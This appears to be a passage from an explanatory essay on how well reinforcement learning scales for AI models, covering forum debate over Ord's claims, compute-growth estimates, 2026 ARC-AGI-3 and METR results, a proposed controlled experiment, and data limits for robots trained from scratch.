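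In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), a commenter named Sharmake rejected Ord's view that pretraining had also stalled. If pretraining still improves models, developers have another way to turn compute into capability, even if Ord is right about RL. Another commenter, Peter, pointed out that expensive reasoning can become training data for the next model, so a running cost today may become a one-off cost later. He also argued that comparing finished models cannot show where a gain came from, because developers change the pretrained model, the RL and the test conditions together.

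### How fast can RL compute grow?

RL compute grew extremely fast while it was small, because developers could shift compute to it from elsewhere in their existing budgets. If RL rose from 1% of pretraining compute for o1, in September 2024, to 100% for Grok 4, in July 2025, that would be a 100-fold increase in ten months. This is only a rough indication, because the two models come from different companies and neither company published a figure. Once RL takes up half the budget or more, it can grow only about as fast as the budget.

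Epoch AI put the growth of pretraining compute at about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion estimated a 12-fold increase in total training compute every two years from 2022 to 2026. At these rates, further increases in RL would take this long:

| Increase in RL compute | At 5 times a year | At 12 times every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |
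| 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 7.4 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 8.6 years | 11.1 years |

The longer figures assume that spending keeps growing at a pace the same commenter thought could last at most two or three more years. They support Ord's claim that a second millionfold increase is out of reach for now, but they do not show that RL gains are about to stop, because a tenfold increase every year or two is still substantial and better algorithms add to it. Another reason RL may take a growing share of compute is that it can teach skills that ordinary text does not.

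Ord's later statements are milder than his essay. In February 2026, he estimated that RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute, and that developers had enough compute for another tenfold increase after that. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". By his rule, the two tenfold increases together would help as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute.

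He also warned that benchmarks might hide the slowdown. RL works best on tasks with answers that a program can check, and benchmarks tend to use such tasks. Scores could keep rising while models improve more slowly at everything else.

### What do the results of 2026 show?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. Humans can solve all of them. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April), the best AI score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

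This is very rapid progress on a task that looks much like classic reinforcement learning, since it involves unfamiliar games, delayed success and a need to explore. It counts against forecasts that language-model agents would stay poor at such tasks for years. It does not refute Ord, who expected the slowdown to come later and to show up more in rising costs than in falling scores.

The scores cannot show how much RL contributed either. The three models come from two companies and differ in pretraining, RL and the amount of reasoning they use. Developers may also have trained their later models on similar games once the benchmark was public. No developer has published how much compute it used for RL on its closed 2026 models, so outsiders cannot plot these scores against RL compute.

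One comparison holds the model constant. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context. Changing the harness raised the score by 37 points with no further training, more than the 33-point gap between the published scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Crediting the whole rise since March to RL would ignore an influence at least this large.

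METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, which is closer to practical work. Ord expected this figure to keep rising in 2026, partly because developers would spend more on inference. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR included an early version of Claude Mythos Preview but warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The measure therefore became unreliable when evidence for or against a slowdown would have been most informative.

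A proper test would start from one pretrained model and train copies with 1, 10 and 100 times as much RL. Each copy would answer the same questions under several fixed limits on how long it can reason. If Ord is right, the copies should score similarly at the same limit, and the extra RL should help mainly when they can reason for longer. Repeating the test with a newer algorithm would show whether the slope has improved, as Epoch AI suspects. Developers could run this test with models they already have, but it would be expensive for anyone else.

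### Robots and other agents trained from scratch

None of this helps much in forecasting agents that start with random weights, which are often limited by how much experience they can get. Hilton and colleagues estimated that a person would need 50 to 500 hours of play to match what an infinitely wide Dota 2 agent could reach after 5 billion interactions, which makes the person 100 to 1,000 times more efficient. A single robot making ten decisions a second would need about 16 years to complete 5 billion interactions.

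Robots can learn faster in simulation or in large groups, and some methods need far less data. But the cost of real-world experience still does not fall as fast as the cost of computing, so a forecast based on growing compute budgets will be too optimistic for robots that must learn mostly in the real world. The fitted laws for game-playing agents come from simulators that generate data easily. These laws can help estimate how large a network to train, but not whether a robot will collect enough data to make use of it.

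Long tasks add another difficulty. In experiments by Park's team, shortening the horizon helped more than enlarging the network. A forecaster for this kind of robot should therefore pay more attention to better algorithms and the supply of data than to how large a network developers can afford.

A forecast for language-model agents has to cover pretraining, RL and inference. In the chess experiments by Shen's team, pretraining loss predicted success after RL very closely, so a forecast based on RL compute alone would miss much of what determines the result. A robot that runs on a pretrained model may need much less experience to understand a scene or an instruction than one trained from scratch, but it still has to learn how its own body moves, and it can learn little about that from text.
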